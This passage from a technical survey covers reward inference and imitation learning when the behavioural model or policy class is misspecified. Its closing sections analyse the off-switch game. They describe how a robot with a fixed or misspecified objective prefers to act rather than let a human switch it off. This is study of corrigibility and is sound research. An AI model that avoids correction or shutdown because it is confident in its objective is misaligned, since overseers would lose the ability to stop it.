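Evaluating rewards at $\gamma_1$ instead does not solve the problem. Shaping at $\gamma_2$ has no effect on the person's behaviour but changes the ranking of policies at $\gamma_1$. Two rewards can then produce the same behaviour but rank policies in opposite orders. Their STARC distance is 1, so any reward the learner returns is at least 0.5 from one of them. Skalse and Abate conclude that none of the three models is $\varepsilon$-robust to any error in the discount factor for $\varepsilon$ below 0.5, except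 in environments where actions have no effect. In their earlier paper, they had written that a nearly correct discount factor would "presumably" give similar results.

Some error in the model of human behaviour is hard to avoid, because people may not have a single discount factor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive behavioural research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, not exponentially.

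The same thing happens if the learner is wrong about the dynamics, the probabilities of different next states. Suppose the learner thinks an action leads to state $s_1$ with probability $p$ and otherwise to $s_2$, but the person acts on a probability of $q$. Adding $k(1-p)$ to the reward for reaching $s_1$ and subtracting $kp$ from the reward for reaching $s_2$ leaves the expected reward unchanged under the learner's probabilities, but raises it by $k(q-p)$ under the person's. With $k = 10{,}000$ and $q - p = 0.01$, the increase is again 100.

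Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid, where trying to move right takes you right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any of these moves, and another gives 2 for each diagonal move and −1 for moving straight right. Both functions reverse the signs for moves to the left. On the slippery grid, the two functions give the same average reward for every action. If the grid isn't slippery, so that trying to move right always takes you straight right, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

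All of these theorems assume that the true reward is in the learner's class and that the learner sees the person's exact policy, so the failures come entirely from errors in the behavioural model.

### Is the worst case too strict?

STARC measures errors relative to how much reward is at stake, so an error can be large by this measure even when the loss in units of reward is small. In the two-action example, the inferred ranking is completely wrong, but acting on it reduces the person's reward by only 0.01.

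Suppose the person's log odds between any two actions in a state differ by at most $\delta$ from what the Boltzmann model predicts. If the learner uses the inferred reward in the same environment, the resulting policy always takes the person's most common action. That action is worse than the best one by at most $\delta/b$, so the total loss is at most

$$\frac{\delta}{b\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, $b = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss is at most 0.2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted total could be as high as 10, so the bound is still useful even though the horizon amplifies the error. This is weak evidence for IRL, however, because the learner could have got the same policy by copying the person's most common actions. The main reason to learn a reward is to reuse it in other settings. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models of behaviour can guarantee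 the right optimal policies after an arbitrary change in the dynamics or discount factor, even if the model is correct.

The discount theorem also relies on extreme rewards, with huge gains and losses at different times that nearly cancel out. Suppose instead that the true and learned rewards both lie between $-B$ and $B$. Switching between $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ changes the value of any policy by at most

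$$\Delta = \frac{B\,|\gamma_1-\gamma_2|}{(1-\gamma_1)(1-\gamma_2)}.$$

Suppose the person is Boltzmann-rational at $\gamma_2$ and the learner assumes $\gamma_1$. If a policy is optimal for the learned reward at $\gamma_2$, each action it picks is at most $2\Delta$ worse than the best one, so its total loss is at most $2\Delta/(1-\gamma_2)$. Limiting the size of rewards therefore bounds the loss by a multiple of the error in the discount factor, though that multiple grows with the cube of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $B = 1$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.95$, an error of 0.0001 gives a bound of 1.6, out of a possible range of 40. An error of 0.01 gives a bound of 200, which is vacuous because it exceeds that range.

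Skalse and Abate acknowledge that STARC distances are strict and that restricting the class of rewards might remove the bad cases. They add that the true reward would then have to be in the restricted class, which makes realizability a serious assumption again. They also describe a probabilistic version of this restriction. If there is a 95% probability that the true reward belongs to a set of plausible rewards, and the learner prefers rewards from that set, then robustness on the set is enough for a guarantee that holds 95% of the time.

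Experimental results are somewhat more encouraging than the worst case. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve.

### Log-concavity

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that reward inference can fail and also prove a guarantee for it. They describe the reward by parameters $\theta$, which the learner fits by maximum likelihood, and measure the error in the behavioural model by KL divergence.

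The failure can occur when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. Given any dataset and any assumed model, one can construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared error in the inferred parameters exceeds half of its largest possible value. The construction makes the exact actions in the dataset more likely without doing the same for nearby actions. Real people are unlikely to behave this way, for example by choosing a steering angle of 12.3 degrees very often but 12.4 degrees almost never.

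The guarantee assumes that the policies are *strongly log-concave*. This means that the log probability of each action, as a function of $\theta$, curves downwards at a rate of at least $c > 0$ in every direction. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big],$$

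where $\pi^*$ is the person's policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed model, and the average is over states the person visits.

The right side measures how badly the assumed model fits with the true parameters. With unlimited data, the fitted parameters $\tilde\theta$ fit at least as well as the true ones, and because of the curvature, parameters at a distance $d$ from $\tilde\theta$ fit worse than $\tilde\theta$ by at least $cd^2/2$. The right side therefore limits how far the true parameters can be from $\tilde\theta$.

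This is a graceful guarantee if $c$ is fixed, but $c$ can be very small. Suppose a person makes a Boltzmann choice between two options, with a single parameter equal to the difference in their rewards. If the person chooses the better option half the time, $c$ is 0.25 and the multiple $2/c$ is 8. If they choose it 99% of the time, $c$ is about 0.01 and the multiple is about 200, so the guarantee is weaker when the person's behaviour is more reliable.

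Log-concavity also rules out the examples behind the discount theorem. Adding a shaping term leaves the assumed model's policy unchanged, so the log probability does not change in that direction and $c$ would have to be zero. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also assume that a single true set of parameters best explains the data. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this assumption and that log-concavity is hard to interpret. They also object to using ordinary distance to compare rewards, because two rewards can be close and still produce opposite rankings.

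Hong, Bhatia and Dragan argue that log-concavity is often natural. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should not make them switch to vanilla. But they found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition. They report that small errors in the behavioural model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward in gridworlds or a lunar landing game, including with demonstrations from real people.

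### Experts who are slightly mistaken

A learner can reduce the ambiguity by watching the same person in several environments, because shaping that has no effect on behaviour in one can affect it in another. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environments. After a warm-up, it picks the one that should reveal most about the still-uncertain parts of the reward. In randomly generated mazes, a version without the warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100.

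Their main theorems assume that the expert follows the maximum causal entropy model exactly, with a known temperature and a reward that is linear in known features. An extension allows the expert to be slightly mistaken. Let $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{mis}}$ be the most value that the expert's own mistakes lose in any of the environments. The learned reward then leads to a loss of at most a constant times

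$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{mis}} + \text{an estimation error that more demonstrations reduce}.$$

The constant on $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{mis}}$ in the proof is about 16. More data cannot remove this part of the loss, but the guarantee is graceful.

The result applies only to mistakes where a single reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. An expert who misunderstands how one of the environments works may not meet this condition. Skalse and Abate's characterisation allows the same kind of error, but doesn't require the same substitute reward to work in every environment.

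The theorem also requires the two rewards to be very close. In the directions that demonstrations can identify, the distance between their weights must be at most $1/R$, where $R$ grows with the square of the horizon. With the settings from the experiments (100 steps, an inverse temperature of 20 and features of length at most one), $R$ is 202,000, so the distance can be at most about 0.000005, compared with a maximum length of one for the weights themselves. Such conditions are often much stricter than necessary, but the theorem covers only tiny mistakes.

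An error in the temperature is no longer harmless here, because the loss directly rewards randomness, so the scale of the reward affects which policy is best. Villin and colleagues show that $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{mis}}$ grows at most with the square of the relative error in the temperature, so doubling a small error roughly quadruples the bound.

### Options the person never considered

A behavioural model also needs to specify the options the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they do not notice the cheaper, larger bag next to it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

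Suppose the cheaper bag is worth 1 more to the shopper. When they notice both bags, they choose by the Boltzmann rule with $b = 1$ and pick the cheaper one 73% of the time. If they notice the cheaper bag on 99% of visits, the robot infers an advantage of 0.96 instead of 1. But if they notice it on fewer than 68% of visits, they buy the expensive bag more than half the time, and the robot wrongly infers that they prefer it.

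Freedman and colleagues tested different kinds of error in four simulated gridworlds, where a robot inferred how much a person disliked lava and long routes from a demonstrated path. The true reward was always among the robot's hypotheses. Regret is relative to a robot that knows the right set of options, so a negative number means that the error helped:

| Options the robot assumes | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
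|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the averages depend on a minority of bad cases, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7. The results for too few and too many options are exact opposites because swapping the person's options with the robot's turns one error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if each set is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's and the person would make the same choice from either.

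The robot makes its worst inferences when the person's choice is the worst of all the options it considers. For example, suppose a person can only choose between two routes through lava and picks the one with slightly less. If the robot leaves out the other route but includes several routes with less lava that the person could not take, it infers that the person likes lava.

The researchers suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming a person had too many options. This makes the most harmful kind of error less likely, but it would not help in the peanut example, where the robot's mistake is to include a bag that the shopper never noticed.

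### Why behaviour cannot supply the behavioural model

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner cannot infer both the behavioural model and the reward from behaviour alone. They define a *planner* as a function $p$ that turns a reward into a policy, with all of the person's biases included. The learner knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly and looks for a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

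Any reward is compatible with a person's policy $\pi$, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns $\pi$. Without further assumptions, whatever the learner does, its regret is at least half the maximum under some possible reward. Observing the person in more environments does not necessarily help.

Scientists usually deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Three useless explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

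- The person wants nothing, and their planner always returns $\pi$.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ does, and greedily maximises it.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever $\pi$ does, and greedily minimises their reward.

Some explanations of a person's behaviour $\pi$ take only a few extra lines of code once $\pi$ is known. Every explanation must contain enough information to produce $\pi$, so no other can be much shorter than these. A realistic account of the person's goals and biases is probably longer, since it contains details that $\pi$ alone does not determine.

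Even if the learner found the realistic account, it could not rule out one in which the reward has the opposite sign and the planner reverses it back. This second account gives the same behaviour from a program of almost the same length. It implies that the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and is systematically wrong about how to get it. An error in the temperature leaves the ranking unchanged only because the Boltzmann model assumes that people tend to choose what is better for them.

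These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, so Armstrong and Mindermann describe their claims about "reasonable" languages as semi-formal. They conclude that the learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about people's rewards or planners that observation cannot provide. One possible source is people's judgements of one another. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, which suggests they already share some of these assumptions.

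## Can a learner imitate an expert that no model in its class matches?

A system that only has to match an expert's performance, in the environment where it watched the expert, does not need to know the expert's reward function. In that case, rewards that explain the expert equally well can be interchangeable. For example, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) considers a person who follows the maximum causal entropy model. Using the logarithm of that person's action probabilities as the reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same.

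### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the reward to be a weighted sum of known features, $r^*(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$. For a driver, the features might be collisions, speed and time in the middle lane. Over $T$ steps, a policy collects average feature totals of

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\phi(s_t)\Big],$$

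and its value is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. A policy with the same totals as the expert therefore earns the same reward, whatever the weights are.

Now suppose the reward is linear only up to an error: $r^*(s) = w\cdot\phi(s) + e(s)$, with $|e(s)| \le \varepsilon$ in every state. Write $\mu_E$ for the expert's feature totals. Then

$$V^{\pi_E} - V^{\pi} = w\cdot\big(\mu_E - \mu(\pi)\big) + \mathbb{E}^{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t e(s_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_t e(s_t)\Big] \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|\mu_E - \mu(\pi)\| + 2T\varepsilon.$$

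With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the last term is 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that is 2% of the largest possible total reward. The loss per step is at most $2\varepsilon$ for any horizon $T$, but the total loss grows with $T$, so the guarantee counts as amplified.

The factor of two is needed, as it is in the bound for optimising a learned reward, because the expert may always visit the better of two states with identical features while the learner always visits the worse one.

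With discounting, *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) gives the corresponding term as $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is also 2 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm searches for a matching policy by repeating two steps. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, then trains the best policy for those weights. When the margin is small enough, it stops and mixes its policies so that their average feature totals are close to the expert's. The number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. With 10 features and $\gamma = 0.99$, about 48,000 demonstrations are enough to lose at most 5 out of a possible 100, with 95% probability.

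None of this requires a behavioural model. The learner copies the results of the expert's behaviour without explaining it, so the expert does not have to be optimal or Boltzmann-rational. However, the learner also copies bad results.

Syed and Schapire avoid this by assuming that the designer knows which features are good. Suppose an expert averages 50 units of progress and 60 of safety, and another policy averages 55 and 65. The second policy is better by 5 for any true weights that are non-negative and add up to one. Their algorithm looks for the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the expert, and that advantage is never negative. But a feature with the wrong sign counts as part of $\varepsilon$ and can make $\varepsilon$ as large as the reward itself. Leaving out an important feature has the same effect. A car with no feature for cyclists could match the expert's speed and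 lane position while driving much too close to cyclists.

Feature matching also assumes that the learner can carry out the best policy for any weights. A robot with weaker joints than its teacher may have no policy that matches the teacher's feature totals.

### A guarantee relative to the nearest model

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee for an expert outside the class. Each candidate is the policy that maximises some linear reward plus $\beta$ times its own entropy, and the expert's policy need not be among them. The learner picks the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best achievable score. Let $\mathbb{P}^\pi$ be the distribution over whole trajectories under $\pi$. With $n$ demonstrations,

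$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathbb{P}^{\pi_E}\,\|\,\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}\big) \;\le\; C\,\min_{\pi}\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathbb{P}^{\pi_E}\,\|\,\mathbb{P}^{\pi}\big) + O\!\left(\frac{d_\star}{\beta n}\right),$$

where the minimum is over the candidates and $d_\star$ is an effective number of features. The theorem leaves the constant $C$ unspecified, but the proof gives $C = 1$. The second term shrinks like $1/n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ in earlier results. The theorem requires a minimum number of demonstrations, and every change in the weights must change the best policy.

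If the best candidate is far from the expert, so is the learner. Suppose that at each of 100 steps the expert picks a particular one of two actions 60% of the time, and the best candidate picks that action 50% of the time. The KL divergence is about 0.02 nats per step, which adds up to about 2 nats over all 100 steps. For a total reward between 0 and 1, a divergence of 2 nats allows a loss of up to 0.93, and more demonstrations do not lower this bound.

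The actual loss may still be zero, for instance if the two actions are equally good. The fitting method is a form of feature matching. Unless the weights reach their size limit, the learned policy has the same average feature totals as the demonstrations, so it earns about as much as the expert under any reward that is linear in the features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also point out that for such rewards, the learner can match the expert's performance without matching its trajectories. The KL bound matters mainly when the true reward depends on something the features omit.

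### How the cost grows with length

*Behaviour cloning* is a simpler method that fits a policy directly to the expert's actions, usually by maximum likelihood. When a language model learns to predict the next token of a text, it clones the behaviour of whoever wrote the text. A cloned policy acts on its own earlier outputs, so people have long worried that small errors would build up over a long sequence.

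If the expert is in the class, they need not. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, quote a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi_E}\big) \;\le\; \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The squared Hellinger distance $D_H^2$ ranges from 0 to 2. If the total reward is between 0 and 1, the learner loses at most $D_H$ in reward. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, this loss is at most 0.058, regardless of sequence length.

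For an expert outside the class, Rohatgi and colleagues look for the smallest factor $C$ in

$$D_H^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi_E}\big) \;\le\; C\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi} D_H^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi_E}\big) + \text{estimation error},$$

and they show that for maximum likelihood it grows with the length $H$.

A made-up example with two candidates shows why. The expert always gives the one correct answer, which is 1,000 tokens long. Model A does the same on 99.9% of prompts, but on the rest it gives the correct token only a 50% chance at every position. Its log loss is $1{,}000\ln 2 = 693$ nats on each of those prompts, or 0.693 averaged over all prompts. Model B gets the first token right only 51% of the time on every prompt and makes no other mistakes, so its average loss is 0.673. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood picks model B, even though model A is right far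 more often. If the answers were 900 tokens long, it would pick model A.

The table gives the factors that Rohatgi and colleagues prove, up to constants. $W$ is the largest ratio between the probabilities that the expert and a candidate assign to a token, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

| Learner | Factor $C$ | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | $H\log W/\delta$ | Infinite in the worst case if $W$ is |
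| Maximum likelihood on several parts of the data, then a contest between the results | $H\log W$ | Finite $W$ |
| Maximum likelihood with the expert's probabilities mixed in | $H\log(Hn)/\delta$ | Expert reveals its probabilities |
| Any method that fits one token at a time | At least $H$, in the worst case | Even with unlimited data |
| Fitting blocks of $K$ tokens | $H/K$ | Two possible tokens, linear models, cost exponential in $K^2$ |
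| $\rho$-estimator | Constant | Impractical to compute |

The loss of reward is of order $\sqrt C$ times the distance from the expert to the nearest candidate. If that distance is 0.01 and $C = 1{,}000$, the loss can be about 0.32.

The *$\rho$-estimator* removes the dependence on length by limiting how much any one sequence can count. It compares candidates in pairs, as disagreement-based regression does, but replaces the log of the probability ratio with a function that stays between −1 and 1. In the example, a rare prompt then counts against model A by at most 1 instead of 693, and the estimator selects A. The data therefore contain the information needed to avoid amplification, but extracting it requires searching over all pairs of candidates with a score that multiplies $H$ probability ratios together.

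Rohatgi and colleagues also give evidence that no fast algorithm can do nearly as well. They study models that choose each token from a weighted sum of fixed features. For these models, a polynomial-time algorithm whose factor grows much more slowly than any power of $H$ would contradict the standard cryptographic assumption that learning parities with noise is hard. (The task is to find which bits of a string determine a yes-or-no label when some labels are wrong.) The result does not rule out a factor such as $\sqrt H$, and it does not cover learners that see the expert's probabilities.

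Fitting blocks of tokens improves accuracy but takes more computation. With $H = 1{,}000$ and $K = 10$, the factor falls from about 1,000 to 100, but the running time is of order $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, before counting constants.

The lower bound for methods that fit one token at a time is weaker than it looks, because its construction uses a best candidate whose squared distance from the expert is only $2^{-H}$. At $H = 1{,}000$, even 1,000 times that error is negligible. The failure of maximum likelihood is more worrying, because it also occurs when the best candidate's error is large enough to matter.

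The answer also depends on how one measures the gap between the expert and the nearest candidate. If that gap is small in chi-squared divergence, the guarantee for maximum likelihood does not depend on length. Model A is not close to the expert by this measure because, on the rare prompts, the expert's answer is $2^{1000}$ times as likely under the expert as under the model.

### Far from the expert but just as good

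Distance from the expert can also be the wrong thing to measure. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* that analyses like Rohatgi and colleagues' are too pessimistic because they ignore the reward.

Suppose an expert mathematician gives a short, advanced proof 99.9% of the time and a long, elementary one 0.1% of the time, while a student model can write only elementary proofs. Every policy the student can represent is almost as far from the expert as possible, so the bounds above are vacuous. Yet one of those policies gets every problem right. The demonstrations do little to help find it, since the student can use only about one in 1,000 of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that this difficulty is a limit on the information in the data, and it arises even with a single step.

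In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own answers, and the expert model scores each one by how likely the expert would have been to give it. The expert might give the elementary proof a probability of 0.1% and an incorrect proof one in a billion, which is enough to tell them apart. This works if the expert's probabilities agree with the reward on the answers that the student can give. If the expert gave 0.2% to a wrong answer that the student can give, the student would learn to prefer that answer to the elementary proof.

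Zhang and colleagues also tested the realizable case on arithmetic puzzles and school and competition mathematics. They used reinforcement learning to turn a small language model into an expert, then trained the original model to imitate it. Cloning matched the expert's accuracy, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. When they instead cloned an expert from outside the model family, the student fell well short of the expert's accuracy. On the GSM8K problems, that expert was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which gets over 95% right. This comparison did not include on-policy distillation from the stronger expert, so it does not show whether interaction would help.

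### Finding out which mistakes are costly

A learner that cannot copy the expert everywhere has to make some mistakes, and demonstrations do not show which ones matter. For example, a robot might be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but not reach it. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that the learner has to act in the environment to find out which mistakes matter.

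If the dynamics are known and computation is free, this is unnecessary. Their algorithm STILE compares every pair of policies and picks the one whose visits to states and actions are closest to the expert's. Its loss from misspecification is at most

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\|d^\pi - d^{\pi_E}\|_1,$$

where $d^\pi$ is the discounted distribution of states and actions under $\pi$. The multiple grows only linearly with the effective horizon, but the number of pairs rules out neural networks. For practical algorithms, the obstacle is Li's worst-case lower bound, given earlier, for learning from an expert outside the class.

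Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add a condition on the class. Let $A_r^\pi(s,a)$ be the *advantage* of an action, meaning how much more reward it leads to than following $\pi$ would. With $\rho_E$ for the distribution of states the expert visits, the *policy completeness error* is

$$\epsilon_\Pi = \max_{\pi\in\Pi,\; r\in\mathcal{R}}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\big[\max_a A_r^\pi(s,a)\big] - \max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_r^\pi(s,a)\big]\Big\}.$$

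$\epsilon_\Pi$ is the part of the possible one-step improvement that the learner's policies cannot achieve. Suppose a self-driving car cannot see hand signals, which matter in 1% of the states the expert visits, and missing one reduces reward by up to 5 units. If the car can otherwise do whatever the expert does, $\epsilon_\Pi$ is at most 0.05.

Their algorithm, GUITAR, alternates between finding a reward that separates the expert from the learner and improving the policy for that reward. It starts its practice runs from chosen states, such as those in the demonstrations, instead of always starting from the beginning. With unlimited demonstrations, its loss is at most

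$$H\epsilon_\Pi + H^2\epsilon + H\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{R}|}{n}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error of the policy training and $n$ is here the number of rounds. More computation shrinks the last two terms but not the first. Over 100 steps, the car would lose at most 5 units to misspecification.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues call a class approximately complete if $\epsilon_\Pi$ is bounded by a constant. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so at $\epsilon_\Pi = 1$ the bound equals the largest possible total reward and is vacuous. The error must also be small for every reward in $\mathcal{R}$ and every policy the learner might pass through. The theorem assumes that $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward. If it instead contains a reward within $\varepsilon$ of the true one everywhere, the argument for feature matching adds $2H\varepsilon$ to the loss. The condition also does not account for whether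 anyone can recover from a mistake, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation for tasks like walking along a cliff.

Practising from the expert's states wastes effort if the learner can never reach them. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that adding other data can help if it covers the states visited by the best policy in the learner's class. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze in which a barrier blocked the expert's route. GUITAR, practising from states on a route that the robot could follow, was the only interactive method that solved it. In other tasks, where the learner's limbs had different lengths and joint ranges from the expert's, GUITAR learned faster than standard inverse reinforcement learning, and behaviour cloning did consistently poorly. The extra data in these experiments came from the best policy available to the learner, which a designer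 would not normally have. (An appendix tests data from worse policies.)

### Asking the expert along the way

If the expert is available during training, the learner can ask what the expert would do in the states the learner reaches. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expert's policy can then be outside the class. Its algorithm OVI instead needs a class that includes the expert's value function $Q^{\pi_E}$, the future reward from taking an action and then following the expert.

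A value function can be much simpler than a policy. An expert may choose between equally good actions in some complicated way, and a learner that only wants the same reward can ignore the pattern. The method uses the identity

$$V^{\pi_E} - V^{\pi} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_h^\pi}\Big[\sum_a\big(\pi_E(a\mid x)-\pi(a\mid x)\big)\,Q_h^{\pi_E}(x,a)\Big],$$

where $d_h^\pi$ is the distribution of states that the learner reaches at step $h$. OVI trains one step at a time so that no candidate value function gives a large gap. The number of questions grows like $H^5/\varepsilon^4$ for a loss of $\varepsilon$, which is polynomial but large.

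This still assumes realizability, but in a different place. If the best candidate is off by at most $\varepsilon_Q$ everywhere, the identity suggests an extra loss of at most $2H\varepsilon_Q$, because the two policies' probabilities differ by at most 2 in total at each step. Viano and colleagues prove that demonstrations alone are not enough under the same assumption, and that a class containing only the true reward is not enough even with interaction.

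The experiments used an expert network of width 64 and narrower learners. OVI achieved higher reward than behaviour cloning, DAgger (an interactive method that copies actions), and an offline method that uses values. Its lead was largest when the learner was much smaller than the expert.

Interaction can matter even more if the demonstrations are noisy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that when each of the expert's actions is corrupted with probability $\eta$, the error bound for any offline method grows exponentially with the horizon $H$ in the worst case. The bound contains a factor of $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$, which over 100 steps is about 190 for 5% noise and 46,000 for 10% noise.

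*Learning When to Stop* (2026) gives a guarantee for a learner that may halt in an unfamiliar environment. When the expert is outside the class, the guarantee weakens gradually with the error of the best policy in the class, which is its chance of departing from the expert at least once in an episode, in either the old environment or the new one. That chance can grow quickly with episode length. A policy with an independent 1% chance of departing at each step has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps.

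## Does an assistant uncertain about its objective still defer when the truth is outside its prior?

The methods in the last two sections mostly learn from a person first and act afterwards. In an *assistance game*, the assistant does both together, so it can ask questions or accept corrections while it works. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines this as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward, $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$, which depends on the state and on both players' actions. The human knows the parameter $\theta$, which describes what they want, but the robot has only a prior over a set $\Theta$ of possible values. Here, realizability means that $R$ has the right form and that the true $\theta$ has positive prior probability.

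In one assistance game, a person wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would infer that $\theta$ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, and both players understand this to mean that the person has almost no preference, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Assistance games therefore give people a reason to teach the robot their preferences through their actions, but this works only if the robot interprets those actions as intended.

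Now suppose the person has no storage space and would rather have ten items than a hundred. No $\theta$ between 0 and 1 expresses this preference. The robot makes at least 90 items whatever the person does, because every hypothesis in $\Theta$ gives all three of the robot's options a positive value.

### Why an uncertain robot lets itself be switched off

AI safety researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. A robot with a fixed objective usually has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot achieve that objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that uncertainty about the objective can remove this reason.

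The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human. The human knows $U$ and the robot does not. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a rational human allows the action when $U$ is positive and presses the off switch when $U$ is negative. Under the robot's beliefs, the three choices are worth

$$\text{act: } \mathbb{E}[U], \qquad \text{stop: } 0, \qquad \text{wait: } \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)].$$

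Since $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ or 0, waiting is never worse than the other two. Its advantage over the better of them is

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)],\; \mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]\big\},$$

which is positive whenever the robot thinks that $U$ could have either sign. The human's decision is free information, and an agent that maximises expected value can only gain from free information that it can act on.

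For example, if the robot gives a 90% probability to $U = 1$ and 10% to $U = -5$, acting is worth 0.4 and waiting is worth 0.9.

### When every hypothesis has the wrong sign

Suppose instead that the true value is $-5$, but every hypothesis in the robot's prior gives $U = 1$. Acting and waiting both seem to be worth 1, so $\Delta = 0$ and the robot is indifferent. If waiting carries any penalty, it acts. It also acts if it thinks the human might press the switch by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove as a corollary that, for a robot certain of $U$, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. They leave the effects of misspecification to future work.

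This can happen even if the prior does not completely rule out the truth. The table gives the value the robot assigns to each choice. In the last column, the robot assumes that the human makes the wrong choice 5% of the time.

| Robot's probability that $U = -5$ | Act | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.400 | 0.900 | 0.830 |
| 1% | 0.940 | 0.990 | 0.938 |
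| 0.1% | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.949 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.950 |

With a 5% error rate, the robot waits only if it gives the bad outcome a probability above about 1.04%.

A robot that gives the bad outcome even a small probability can still learn from objections. Suppose that probability starts at one in a million, and the human objects to the action several times, with an independent 5% chance of error each time. Each objection multiplies the odds of the bad outcome by 19. After four objections its probability is about 12%, so the robot defers. A robot that started at zero would treat any number of objections as mistakes.

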